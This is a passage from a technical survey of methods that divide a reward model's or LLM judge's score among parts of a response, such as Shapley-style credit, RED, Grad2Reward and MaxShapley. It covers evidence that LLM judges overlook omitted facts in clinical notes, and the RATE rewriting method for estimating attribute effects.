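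The same feature of PPO creates a problem that the theorem doesn't cover. Ignoring earlier rewards is harmless only if later words can't change them, and in SCAR they can, because A's credit depends on the sentence that follows it. Suppose the second sentence had been C, "Canberra is Australia's capital city." C alone scores 4, and the repetitive reply A plus C scores 3.5, so the formula gives A and C 1.75 each. This reply is worse than A plus B, which scored 4, but C gets 1.75 where B got only 0.5. A's credit drops from 3.5 to 1.75, but PPO ignores that loss when evaluating C because A came earlier. PPO still favors C if 20% of the reward is left at the end, since the rewards from the start of the second sentence onward then total 2.1 with C and 1.2 with B.

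The arbitrary constant can affect training in the same way. With 10 points added to every score, writing B earns 5.5 while stopping after A earns nothing more, so training can treat the two replies differently even though their total scores are equal. It is unclear whether training rewards repetition or length in this way in practice. SCAR's summaries had a fixed limit of 53 tokens, which would hide much of the effect, and the judges' preferences suggest that nothing went badly wrong.

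Testing credits directly requires a case where the correct credits are known. Li, Lee and Bareinboim built one, a small decision problem in which the first action leads to one of two branches. On the first branch, the last action determines the reward. On the other, a coin toss determines it whatever the agent does, so the last action should get zero credit even when the reward is 1. Their method gave it zero, as did the advantage, a standard measure of how much better an action is than the agent's average. The other methods they tried did not. SCAR's experiments include no comparable test. Researchers could build one for text by making up a reward, such as one point for each of five required facts, training a reward model on comparisons that follow this rule, and checking whether the credit goes to the facts.

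*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, argues that a claim about a part's credit is incomplete until it states what would have replaced the part, who would have written the rest, and how the result would have been scored. The survey treats scores from judges and process reward models as proxies until they are calibrated against actual replacements. Yet it suggests that SCAR could serve as a gold standard for methods that need less computation. This seems premature by the survey's own criteria, because SCAR replaces parts with blanks, which the language model would not have written instead.

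### Differences between prefix scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, divide the reward without making any holes. They read the reward model's score after every token and credit each token with the change:

$$d_k = r(x, y_{1:k}) - r(x, y_{1:k-1})$$

In the Canberra example, RED gives A the score of A minus the score of the bare prompt, and gives B whatever it adds to the score of A. The Shapley value averages over both orders of the sentences, while RED uses only the order in which they were written. If the bare prompt scores 0, A gets 4 and B gets 0. RED never uses a score for B without A, so a single pass through the reward model produces all the scores it needs. The credits add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the bare prompt, so a constant added to every score cancels.

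The drawback is that each part's credit depends on prefix scores, which ordinary preference training does not determine. RED's argument that a reward model naturally provides a running evaluation at each token is hard to reconcile with Nikulkov's near-chance results at the halfway point.

Training on these credits still worked well. On the Nectar question set, PPO with RED brought a LLaMA 7B model to an average reward of 3.475, compared with 1.455 for ordinary PPO. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the untrained model's 59.5% of the time, up from 33.5% with ordinary PPO. The results were less impressive for the newer LLaMA 3. RED raised its average reward from 3.965 to 5.625. Its wins in GPT-4's comparisons rose from 38.0% to 44.5%, but its losses rose from 25.5% to 31.5%, so its lead over the untrained model stayed about the same.

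RED can train a model well even if its credits for individual tokens are doubtful. Its credits from token $k+1$ to the end sum to the final score minus the score of the first $k$ tokens, because the scores in between cancel. Two continuations of the same prefix share that prefix score, however wrong it is, so the comparison between them depends only on their final scores, as in ordinary RLHF. The prefix scores act as a moving reference point that can speed up or slow down learning but doesn't change which continuation ranks higher. RED also avoids the problem with repeated sentences, because later words can't alter earlier credits.

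To test RED's sensitivity, Li and colleagues added random noise to the credit of every token but the last, with a spread as large as that of the credits within the response, and adjusted the last credit to keep the total the same. The language model still did better than with a single final reward. They present this as evidence of robustness, which it is. But it also means that a training gain doesn't show that the credits are accurate, since badly corrupted credits can produce one too.

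The test covers only random errors, which average out over many responses. An evaluator that marks down every isolated sentence beginning with "It" makes the same error each time, and a method like SCAR would pass that error on to the language model.

### Learned shares and gradients

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked on the same idea as SCAR at about the same time in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. They compute each token's contribution with SHAP or LIME, which both mask tokens. A softmax turns the contributions into positive shares that sum to one, and each token gets its share of the reward. Because they regard the contributions as noisy, they combine different sets of them. They use Bayesian optimization, a search procedure, to try 25 mixtures, training a language model briefly on each and looking for the mixture that gives the highest reward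 on held-out prompts.

On the helpful part of HH-RLHF, training with SHAP alone gave an average reward of 5.91 and LIME alone gave 5.86, compared with 5.94 for a single final reward. Their win rates over the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, were somewhat higher, at 54.0% and 54.4% against 48.7% for the single final reward. An optimized mixture of SHAP and LIME reached a reward of 6.58 and a win rate of 56.3%. Adding attention weights to the mixture lowered the reward to 5.74, which suggests either that the search had difficulty optimizing three components or that the results are noisy. Koo and colleagues say they did not expect much from the explanation methods alone because, in theory, dividing the reward this way does not change the optimum. The search selects whatever division trains best, so its success is even weaker evidence about which tokens earned the reward.

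When a reward is negative, the softmax gives the largest share of the penalty to the sentence that helped most. Credits of 3.5 and 0.5 become shares of 95% and 5%, so a reward of 4 gives sentence A 3.8 points. If the reward model's scale were 10 points lower, the same reply would have a reward of −6 and A would get −5.7. Subtracting a typical score for the prompt before dividing would not be enough, because responses that score below it would still have the problem. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes a method that divides the reward first among sentences and then among tokens. It also uses shares that can't be negative, but it multiplies them by a response-level advantage, so all parts of a response move in the same direction.

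Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, leave the text intact and look inside an LLM judge. The judge reads the complete response and a criterion, such as whether medical advice mentions a certain risk, and answers true or false. Each token enters the judge as a vector $e_t$, its embedding. Zhang and colleagues multiply this vector by $g_t$, the gradient of the verdict's log probability for that token:

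$$b_t = g_t \cdot e_t$$

A softmax over the $b_t$ gives each token's share of the reward for meeting the criterion. One backward pass through the judge yields all the shares without requiring any altered text.

The calculation still has an implicit baseline, because $b_t$ is justified by the fact that its sum over all tokens approximates the difference between the judge's output on the response and its output when every embedding is zero. No judge has processed a text made of zero vectors, and the approximation is reliable only for small changes, while erasing a whole response is a large one. The gradient accurately measures the effect of slightly changing a token in an otherwise complete response. That is a sensible thing to measure, and it avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it isn't the same as the token's contribution. If two sentences each satisfy the criterion and the judge is almost certain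 of its verdict, small changes to either have hardly any effect. All the $b_t$ are then close to zero, and the softmax moves toward an even split unless its temperature is very low.

The experiments used a frozen copy of the model in training as the judge, and a larger model graded the results. The main baseline was GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to a prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit. On HealthBench, a test of medical consultations, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after training with GRPO and 44.5 after training with Grad2Reward. Grad2Reward also reached GRPO's level in a little over half the training steps.

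Grad2Reward comes with an ablation that bears on whether the division matters. It replaces $b_t$ with the size of the gradient alone, which ignores whether a token pushed toward or away from the verdict. The paper reports that these variants beat GRPO on all four benchmarks, but the scores it lists for GRPO there are those of the untrained model. Against the GRPO scores in the main results, the variants do better on two benchmarks and worse on two:

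| Division of the reward | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same credit for every token (GRPO) | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| Gradient size, L1 | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Gradient size, L2 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Gradient times embedding | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

This correction strengthens the evidence for Grad2Reward's particular division, since splitting the reward by gradient size brought no consistent benefit, but the evidence is still indirect. Part of any gain could come from position, because the method credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that point on and then subtracts the average over all tokens in the group. When the rewards are positive, this sum shrinks toward the end of a response, so the last words fall below average even in an excellent answer. Running an even split through the same formula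 would show how much of the improvement is due to position, which the comparison with GRPO doesn't show.

### Credit for source documents

Many of these difficulties arise because removing a sentence from a response damages the remaining text, whereas removing a document from a set leaves the other documents intact. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) divides credit among the documents that an AI search engine retrieves before it writes an answer, so that publishers can be paid for their contributions. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) likewise uses Shapley values where a model offers several candidate recommendations that can each stand alone.

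In the direct method, which Patel and colleagues call FullShapley, the search model writes a new answer using only a subset of the documents, and an LLM judge grades it. The method then subtracts the grade of the answer written with no documents. This comes close to the refilling that the SCAR paper describes as ideal. The judge reads only complete answers, and the zero point measures how well the model does without documents.

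Judging was the weak point of the method. Two answers that people would consider equivalent received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs, although repeated grading of the same answer gave nearly the same result. A Shapley value calculated from such grades therefore partly reflects how the search model phrased each answer. Averaging over several rewrites of the answer for each subset would help, but it would add to the 64 answers that six documents already require.

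MaxShapley avoids generating answers repeatedly. An LLM splits the displayed answer into key points and rates how well each document supports each point. The remaining steps are arithmetic. The value of a set of documents is the highest rating in the set for each key point, averaged over the points. If, for one key point, document D has a rating of 0.9 and document E a rating of 0.6, MaxShapley splits the first 0.6 equally between them and gives the remaining 0.3 to D, so D gets 0.6 and E gets 0.3. Leave-one-out effects would be 0.3 for D and 0 for E. If both documents had a rating of 0.9, both effects would be zero, even though both documents support the point.

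Patel and colleagues tested this on about 100 questions from each of three collections, with six documents per question. On MuSiQue, where an answer must combine facts from two documents, the overlap between MaxShapley's top-ranked documents and those that human annotators considered relevant was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as FullShapley. On the other two collections, it agreed with the annotators better than FullShapley did, even though FullShapley's judge was also given a reference answer.

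Human relevance labels somewhat favor MaxShapley, because the labels and MaxShapley both measure whether a document supports the answer, not whether the search model used it. If the model learned a fact in training and did not use the document that states it, MaxShapley gives the document full credit, while FullShapley, at least in principle, gives it none. Support may be the fairer basis for paying publishers, but finding out what caused an answer requires removing documents and generating the answer again.

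## Deleting facts from documents that LLM judges grade

If deleting a sentence leaves the score unchanged, the sentence may still have mattered, because LLM judges may not penalize the loss of important information. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The judges usually marked down a note containing a false statement, but they barely distinguished a complete note from one that lacked a fact as important as a drug allergy.

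The test imitates AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such drafts. The usual automatic check is an LLM judge that reads the transcript alongside the note, so it has the information it needs to find a missing fact.

### Building the pairs of notes

Two public collections pair consultations with notes written by clinicians. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts, and every note omitted or misstated something material, with an average of 10.7 such problems per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Because the notes already lack several facts, they are a poor baseline for measuring the effect of deleting one more.

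The researchers therefore built their own reference from the transcripts. A model read each transcript, without seeing any note, and listed the facts that a complete note must contain, each with a supporting quotation. Three further model calls checked for unsupported items, trivia and outside information. On consultations the researchers had scripted, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had written down. They used the lists to repair the notes, then paired each repaired note with one or more flawed copies that each differed from it in one fact. In 298 of the 500 pairs, the flawed copy has a fact removed, and in the other 202 it has one added or altered. The main results use 495 pairs, 293 of them omissions.

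Complete removal was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. A model located every mention, and the researchers deleted them and fixed the grammar where necessary. A panel of models from two families then checked whether the fact was gone, whether any other fact had been removed with it, and whether the note still read naturally. Of 126 attempts, 71 passed. The check for naturalness helps in interpreting the scores, because missingness bias should be small in a note that shows no sign of a cut.

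The researchers also made partial omissions on purpose. In 86 of the 293 test omissions, a fragment of the fact survives. In another 57, the main statement is gone but the fact still appears elsewhere in the note, as when the allergy list is blank but the allergy appears in the treatment plan. Two models graded the severity of each loss, and 151 of the 293 counted as critical, meaning the error could plausibly change treatment or create a safety risk.

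### Comparing a note with its twin

The first measure, paired discrimination, gives the judge both notes separately and compares the two scores:

$$D = P(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{intact}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{intact}})$$

A judge that can't tell the notes apart gets 0.5. For omissions, the comparison is a leave-one-out effect reduced to its sign.

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model. The designs differ in whether the judge checks only accuracy or also completeness, whether it answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answers once or has eight answers combined. The last two columns show how often each design flagged a single note as faulty.

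| Judge's instructions and answer | D, added or altered fact | D, omitted fact | Notes with an omission flagged (%) | Intact notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Accuracy, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Accuracy, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3 | 31.8 |
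| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

Discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The first four rows make the problem look worse than it is, because judges told to check only accuracy have no reason to penalize an omission. The evidence for what Fox and colleagues call omission blindness is in the last four rows, where the instructions mention missing information and discrimination for omissions is still only 0.54 to 0.63.

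When the judge gave a single score for accuracy and completeness, the two notes tied in 63% of omission pairs, which the averages don't show. The flawed note scored lower in 27%, so it must have scored higher in about 10%. Anyone using this judge to compute leave-one-out effects would get exactly zero for nearly two-thirds of the facts, and about half of the facts in the set were critical.

Judges had more trouble detecting an omission when traces of the fact remained in the document. With the best design, discrimination was 0.690 when the fact was completely removed, 0.607 when a fragment remained and 0.526 when the fact also appeared elsewhere. The importance of the fact mattered somewhat less, with discrimination of 0.683 for critical facts and 0.568 for the least important ones.

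The comparison between errors and omissions isn't perfectly controlled, because all the added and altered facts come from an earlier round of construction, while most of the omissions are newer. But when the researchers kept only the newer omissions, the gap for the best design widened slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329. They found the same pattern when they repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, which scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. People may not share this weakness. In an earlier experiment on AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements.

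### Flagging a note on its own

A hospital has only one version of each note, so the judge has no intact copy to compare it with. A detection rate then means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of intact notes that the same judge flags. The yes/no judge that checks completeness flagged 40.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 31.8% of the intact ones. None of the eight designs separated the two groups reliably at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less, the most that Fox and colleagues consider practical. The Gemini judge did better with one of the same prompts, flagging 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the intact ones, so not all judges fail on single notes.

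Rewording the instructions helped little. One judge that Composo, the company behind the study, uses in its own products had a line stating that omissions are not errors. Discrimination was 0.518 with that line, 0.505 without it, and 0.556 with an added instruction to report omissions. The added instruction raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without increasing the false-alarm rate, which was already 12.1%. Asking a judge eight times instead of once raised discrimination by 0.01 to 0.05. Automated searches for a better prompt produced no improvement that held up on new consultations.

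The GPT judge answered without reasoning first in all these tests. Gemini can't run with reasoning switched off, so it ran at its minimal setting, which may explain some of its advantage. When Fox and colleagues gave the GPT judge a large reasoning budget with the plain prompt for accuracy and completeness, its discrimination on a subset of 131 omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670. Reasoning also helped it detect added and altered facts, so the gap between those errors and omissions remained.

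### Listing the facts and checking each one

A judge asked "Is anything missing?" has no particular passage to examine. Fox and colleagues instead ask a series of narrower questions. A model that has not seen the note lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 for each note. A second step removes weak items and grades the rest by severity. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

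They also tested a single prompt that tells the judge to list the facts and check them in one reasoning pass. An earlier automated search had written the prompt, but it worked only once the judge had room to reason. Because the judge gave most intact notes 10 out of 10, the researchers flagged any note that scored lower.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged (%) | Intact notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
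| Best ordinary design | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6 | 2.7 |
| List and check in one prompt, with reasoning | 36.9 | 6.2 |
| Simple fact check, flag if anything is missing | 99.0 | 98.7 |

The last row shows why a list of facts isn't enough. Any sensible note leaves out some of what a patient said, so a system that treats every gap as an error flags nearly everything. Averaging the verdicts makes omissions hard to detect, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On the smaller test set, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and false-alarm rate.

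To test whether the list of facts helps without separate verdicts, the researchers gave an ordinary judge the finished list but still asked for one overall score. Discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. With a separate verdict for each fact, it was 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about 30% of the improvement, and the separate verdicts account for most of the rest.

The case for the single prompt is less clear. With the same reasoning budget, the plain prompt and the prompt that tells the judge to list facts had nearly the same discrimination (0.670 and 0.669). The listing prompt's advantage was that intact notes scored exactly 10, which allowed a simple threshold. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain prompt would have allowed one too. They chose the flagging rules for both methods after seeing some results, although the rules then worked on further notes.

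Fact-by-fact checking also has weaknesses. The average share of facts present is a poor guide to false statements (discrimination of 0.661), since inventing a symptom doesn't remove a real one. The separate checks also flagged none of the 57 notes that stated the deleted fact a second time, while the single prompt flagged four. Whether this is a failure is debatable, because the information is still there, but the researchers point out that the second mention is usually under a different heading, where a hurried doctor might miss it.

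Composo sells evaluation tools and designed the pipeline of separate checks. The pipeline also resembles the procedure used to create the test, which could give it an advantage. However, the simple fact check in the last row used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, and its underlying score had a discrimination of 0.817. A physician who didn't know which method had produced which verdict sided with the pipeline in all ten of its disagreements with the best ordinary judge, but that physician is one of the paper's authors. The group has released its notes, prompts and judgments on the test set, so others can check the results.

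On notes from three commercial scribes, false alarms rose from 2.7% to 22.4% for the separate checks and from 6.2% to 44.2% for the single prompt. Some of these alarms may be real omissions, since the "clean" notes had only passed an audit with a strict standard for what counts as an error. In that audit, reported in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), one model reviewed 1,295 suspected errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones.

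The study covers only English clinical notes from general practice and outpatient consultations with actors or scripted patients. Such notes also suit the remedy unusually well, because a transcript records what happened and doctors broadly agree on what a note is for. It would be much harder to list everything that a good answer to an open-ended question must contain.

### Gaps with the original alongside

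Language models have had trouble with omissions even on much easier tasks. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. A short program can solve the task perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40.0% on code. When the researchers instead inserted lines that didn't belong, the three models tested this way scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

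Their explanation is that attention needs a token to draw on, and a deletion leaves none. Marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 66.9% to 83.3%. This fits the explanation, but the marker also makes the task easier for any reader, because it shows how many gaps there are and where.

*Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran the test with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 23% and 45% on code in two versions of the experiment. In those versions, it listed an average of 26 and 13 lines per code example as missing, when fewer than four were. These figures imply that it found over 90% of the missing lines both times and lost most of its points by listing lines that were still there. In earlier results on code, the main problem was overlooking missing lines.

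The weakness also appears with images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent vision models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on images from which an editor had removed an essential part of an object. When asked directly about that part, the models correctly answered that it wasn't visible only 39.6% to 70.1% of the time, compared with 97.6% for people. Asking about one specific item therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, at least when a model can guess from the rest of the image what should be there.

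The experiment with markers complicates the choice of baseline for attribution. Deleting a sentence cleanly leaves a natural text, but the evaluator may not detect the loss. Leaving a visible blank makes the loss easier to detect, but the blank itself may lower the score.

### Harmful cuts that a judge called recoverable

A judge can also misjudge a deletion that someone points out to it. *Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that shortens chatbot answers by hiding any sentence that a separate model calculates is implied by the text already shown. The method scored well on every automatic measure, but when the researchers read 936 of the hidden passages in context, they found that 59.4% of the cuts had removed needed content or damaged the form of the answer.

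Many of the mistakes involved repeated wording. In a list of baby names, "It is a unisex name" might follow several entries. The model treats the second occurrence as implied by the first because the wording is identical, even though it describes a different name. In other cases the method hid the answer itself, such as "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na", because it looks like a restatement of a question about the symbol for sodium.

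Alyosify and colleagues also asked an LLM judge, Phi-3.5-mini, whether a reader could recover what each cut had removed. It rated about nine in ten of the harmful cuts as recoverable. It scored 0.53 to 0.64 at separating harmful cuts from acceptable ones, where 0.5 is chance. Phi-3.5-mini is a small and fairly old model, and a stronger judge might well do better. Still, this judge didn't have to find the gap, so its errors must have a different cause from the one Fu and colleagues propose. It may have matched the missing words to similar words nearby without checking what they referred to.

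Raising the method's threshold for calling a sentence implied from 0.5 to 0.99 still left about 60% of its cuts harmful. Stricter rules helped, chiefly one that only text in the same list item could justify cutting part of that item. With these rules, about one cut in ten was harmful on new prompts. A fact-by-fact judge would need a similar restriction, or it could accept one patient's allergy as evidence that the note records another patient's.

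### Errors that register but do not change the grade

If a judge's score doesn't change after a deletion, its internal state may not have responded to the loss, or may have reflected it without affecting the grade. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied the internal processing of Themis and Prometheus, two LLM judges trained specifically to grade text. They gave each judge a news summary and a copy with one error, such as a wrong name or number. They then reran the judge on the faulty copy while replacing some of its internal values with those from the clean summary. If this restores the clean summary's rating, the replaced values carried the effect of the error.

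Both judges have 32 layers. The error first registered at the altered word, in layers 0 to 5. Attention in the middle layers carried the information to the end of the input, where the rating became readable only around layer 25 or 26. An error could therefore register early without affecting the rating.

The study doesn't show whether this happens, because Vasava and Jiang analyzed only pairs in which the rating changed, which excluded the undetected errors that would answer the question. None of their eight kinds of error is a deletion, and their method for locating where an error registers needs an altered word to start from, which a deletion doesn't leave. A researcher could instead train a small classifier on the judge's internal values at the end of the input and test whether it can separate flawed notes from intact ones in consultations it hasn't seen. Success would show that the information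 is present, but not that the judge treats it as a fault.

The clinical notes offer some indirect evidence that an omission can affect a judge too weakly to show in a single score. When the judge gave eight scores instead of one, ties fell from 63% to 41% of the omission pairs. The share in which the flawed note scored lower rose by 16 points, and the share in which it scored higher rose by about 6. So in some of the ties, rounding to a single whole number had hidden a small effect in the right direction. The same loss of information is plainer in the averaged fact-by-fact verdicts, where the system recorded the missing fact but averaging diluted it.

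For judges that write out their reasoning, researchers could count how often the reasoning mentions the missing fact and, separately, how often the score drops. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models answering questions that lack necessary information. It records whether the reasoning mentions the gap and, separately, whether the model abstains from guessing in its final answer.

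### What a zero effect can mean

A simplified formula shows why the score alone can't settle the matter. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge detects the absence of a part, $d$ the drop in score when it does, and $m$ any further drop that comes from traces of the deletion, such as a sentence that begins mid-thought. The expected leave-one-out effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{effect}] = p\,d + m$$

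An experimenter observes only the total:

| Deleted part | $p$ | $d$ | $m$ | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor detail, loss always detected | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Critical fact, loss rarely detected | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Critical fact, loss always detected | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentence, clumsy cut | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first two rows would lead a researcher to treat a critical fact as a minor detail. The last two would make an irrelevant sentence look critical, just as black squares made irrelevant image regions look critical. The two errors call for opposite precautions. Smoothing the text around a cut reduces $m$, but it may also reduce $p$, because a clumsy join is one of the few signs that something is missing. The low discrimination on clinical notes was measured on cuts that a panel had checked for smoothness. Researchers who delete sentences without such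 a check may see larger effects that are caused by clumsy joins rather than by the missing facts.

If removing the allergy didn't change the grade, a near-zero effect correctly describes the judge's behavior, and that is enough for someone who only wants to predict grades. It doesn't show that the allergy was unimportant to the patient, or that the judge never checked it. Shapley values have the same problem, because they average scores from the same insensitive judge.

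Deleting a fact can also have a small effect because the fact is repeated elsewhere, as when two source documents support the same point. Deleting every mention at once tests for this, but in the clinical notes that was often impossible without damaging the rest of the text.

Two controls help show whether a score stayed the same because the deleted part was unimportant or because the judge missed the loss. The first is to delete parts that people agree are essential and see how often the score falls. If it falls for only 30% of them, an unchanged score for any other part is weak evidence that the part is unimportant. The second is to alter the part instead of deleting it, for example by changing "allergic to penicillin" to "no known allergies". If the score falls after the alteration but not after the deletion, the judge isn't ignoring allergies altogether. However, the size of the fall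 doesn't measure what the original statement contributed, because the false statement does harm of its own.

The difference between the two kinds of error also suggests that deletion is biased toward finding sentences that lost points rather than those that made the answer good. Suppose a judge starts from full marks and subtracts points for each error it finds. Every correct sentence then has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even if the judge checked them all, while deleting a wrong sentence raises the score. The pen solution would get the same grade with or without "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars," but if the 12 were a 13, deleting the sentence would raise the grade.

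## Rewriting whole responses instead of deleting parts

When part of a response is deleted, the score may reflect the gap itself, or it may not reflect the lost content at all. Researchers can avoid gaps by having a language model rewrite the whole response to change one property and keep everything else the same. Like conditional filling for classifiers, this gives the evaluator only plausible text. However, the experiment then measures how a general property, such as length or positive tone, affects the score, rather than how much a particular sentence contributes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) is a version of this method that corrects for some of the rewriting model's mistakes.

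### Treatment effects

Subtracting the average score of short answers from that of long ones isn't a reliable way to test whether a reward model favors length. If the long answers in the collection also tend to be more helpful, the difference can be large even when length has no effect on the score. The long and short answers may also belong to different prompts, in which case the arbitrary constant that a Bradley-Terry score carries for each prompt doesn't cancel.

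Reber and colleagues instead use a definition from causal statistics. They imagine two versions of every response, $Y(1)$ with the attribute and $Y(0)$ without it, identical in all other respects. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average difference between their scores:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

The average treatment effect (ATE) of an attribute, such as length, is how much it raises the reward model's score on average across all responses. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only responses that have the attribute, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers only those that lack it. For example, shortening a long answer might lower its score by 1 point on average, while lengthening a short one might raise it by 3. If 30% of the answers are long, the ATT is 1, the ATU is 3, and the ATE is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3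 = 2.4. A developer who worries that training will make short answers longer would want the ATU.

### Rewriting twice

Each response exists in only one version, so RATE has GPT-4o write a second, with an instruction such as to make the answer longer and change nothing else. But in the published examples, GPT-4o also fixes typos, removes stray formatting code and makes the tone slightly more formal.

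A hypothetical reward model adds 2 points for positive sentiment and 1 point for having no typos. It gives a positive film review with typos a score of 5. GPT-4o rewrites the review to be negative but also fixes the typos, so the score falls by 2 and rises by 1, to 4. The difference between the original and the rewrite is 1, half the true effect of sentiment. RATE therefore has GPT-4o rewrite the negative version to be positive again, which scores 6, and compares the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so the difference is 2.

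| Original | Score | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Single comparison | Double comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with typos | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Negative, with typos | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

If half the reviews are positive and half are negative, the errors in the single comparison cancel and the estimated ATE is correct. If 80% are positive, the estimate would be 1.4. The estimated ATT and ATU are wrong in both cases, and would falsely suggest that this reward model raises scores for added cheerfulness more than it lowers them for lost cheerfulness.

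In general, let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$. The double comparison for one response is

$$R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big) \quad \text{if } W=1$$

$$R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) \quad \text{if } W=0$$

The averages of these two expressions estimate the ATT and the ATU, and their average, weighted by the size of each group, estimates the ATE. The procedure needs two new texts per response, far fewer than refilling every possible gap by sampling would require. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews this way cost about $60.

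Reber and colleagues also tested an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel. ArmoRM, a public reward model, gave 0.064 to a review that starts "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date". A rewrite that starts with "Picture" and has normal spelling scored 0.096, and a second rewrite, which starts with "Imagine" again, scored 0.095. The single comparison, between the original and the first rewrite, estimates the effect of an opening vowel at −0.032, while the double comparison, between the two rewrites, estimates it at −0.001.

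### Two assumptions and how they fail

To justify the method, Reber and colleagues divide a response into the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and features $\xi$ that it may change, such as grammar. They assume that the reward is a sum in which the changeable features have their own term:

$$R = R_{W,Z}(x,W,Z) + R_\xi(x,\xi)$$

They also assume that each rewrite draws $\xi$ afresh from the same distribution, whatever the text was like before and whichever way the attribute changes. The expected scores of both rewrites then contain the same average of $R_\xi$, and subtraction leaves

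$$R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z)$$

which is the effect of the attribute alone. Under these assumptions, and with bounded rewards and independently sampled data, they prove that all three estimates are unbiased and approach the true effects as the sample grows.

RATE's estimate is wrong for the original review if the effect of sentiment on the score depends on whether the text has typos. Suppose the original, a positive review with typos, scores 5 and a negative version with the same typos would score 3, while GPT-4o's clean rewrites score 7 for the positive version and 4 for the negative. RATE compares the two rewrites and returns 3, which is the effect of sentiment in GPT-4o's clean prose, but the effect in the original review is 2.

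The assumption about $\xi$ fails if rewriting in one direction introduces a change that rewriting in the other direction reverses. Suppose that making a review negative also makes it false, which lowers its score by 3 points, and that making it positive again restores the truth. If the two rewrites score 1 and 6, RATE estimates the effect of sentiment as 5 points instead of 2. The published samples include a similar case, a response listing what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do, which scored 0.107. To make it negative, GPT-4o changed the phrase to "is unable to", and the score fell to 0.039. The next rewrite restored the meaning and scored 0.109. The difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites is probably due more to the reversed claim than to the gloomier tone.

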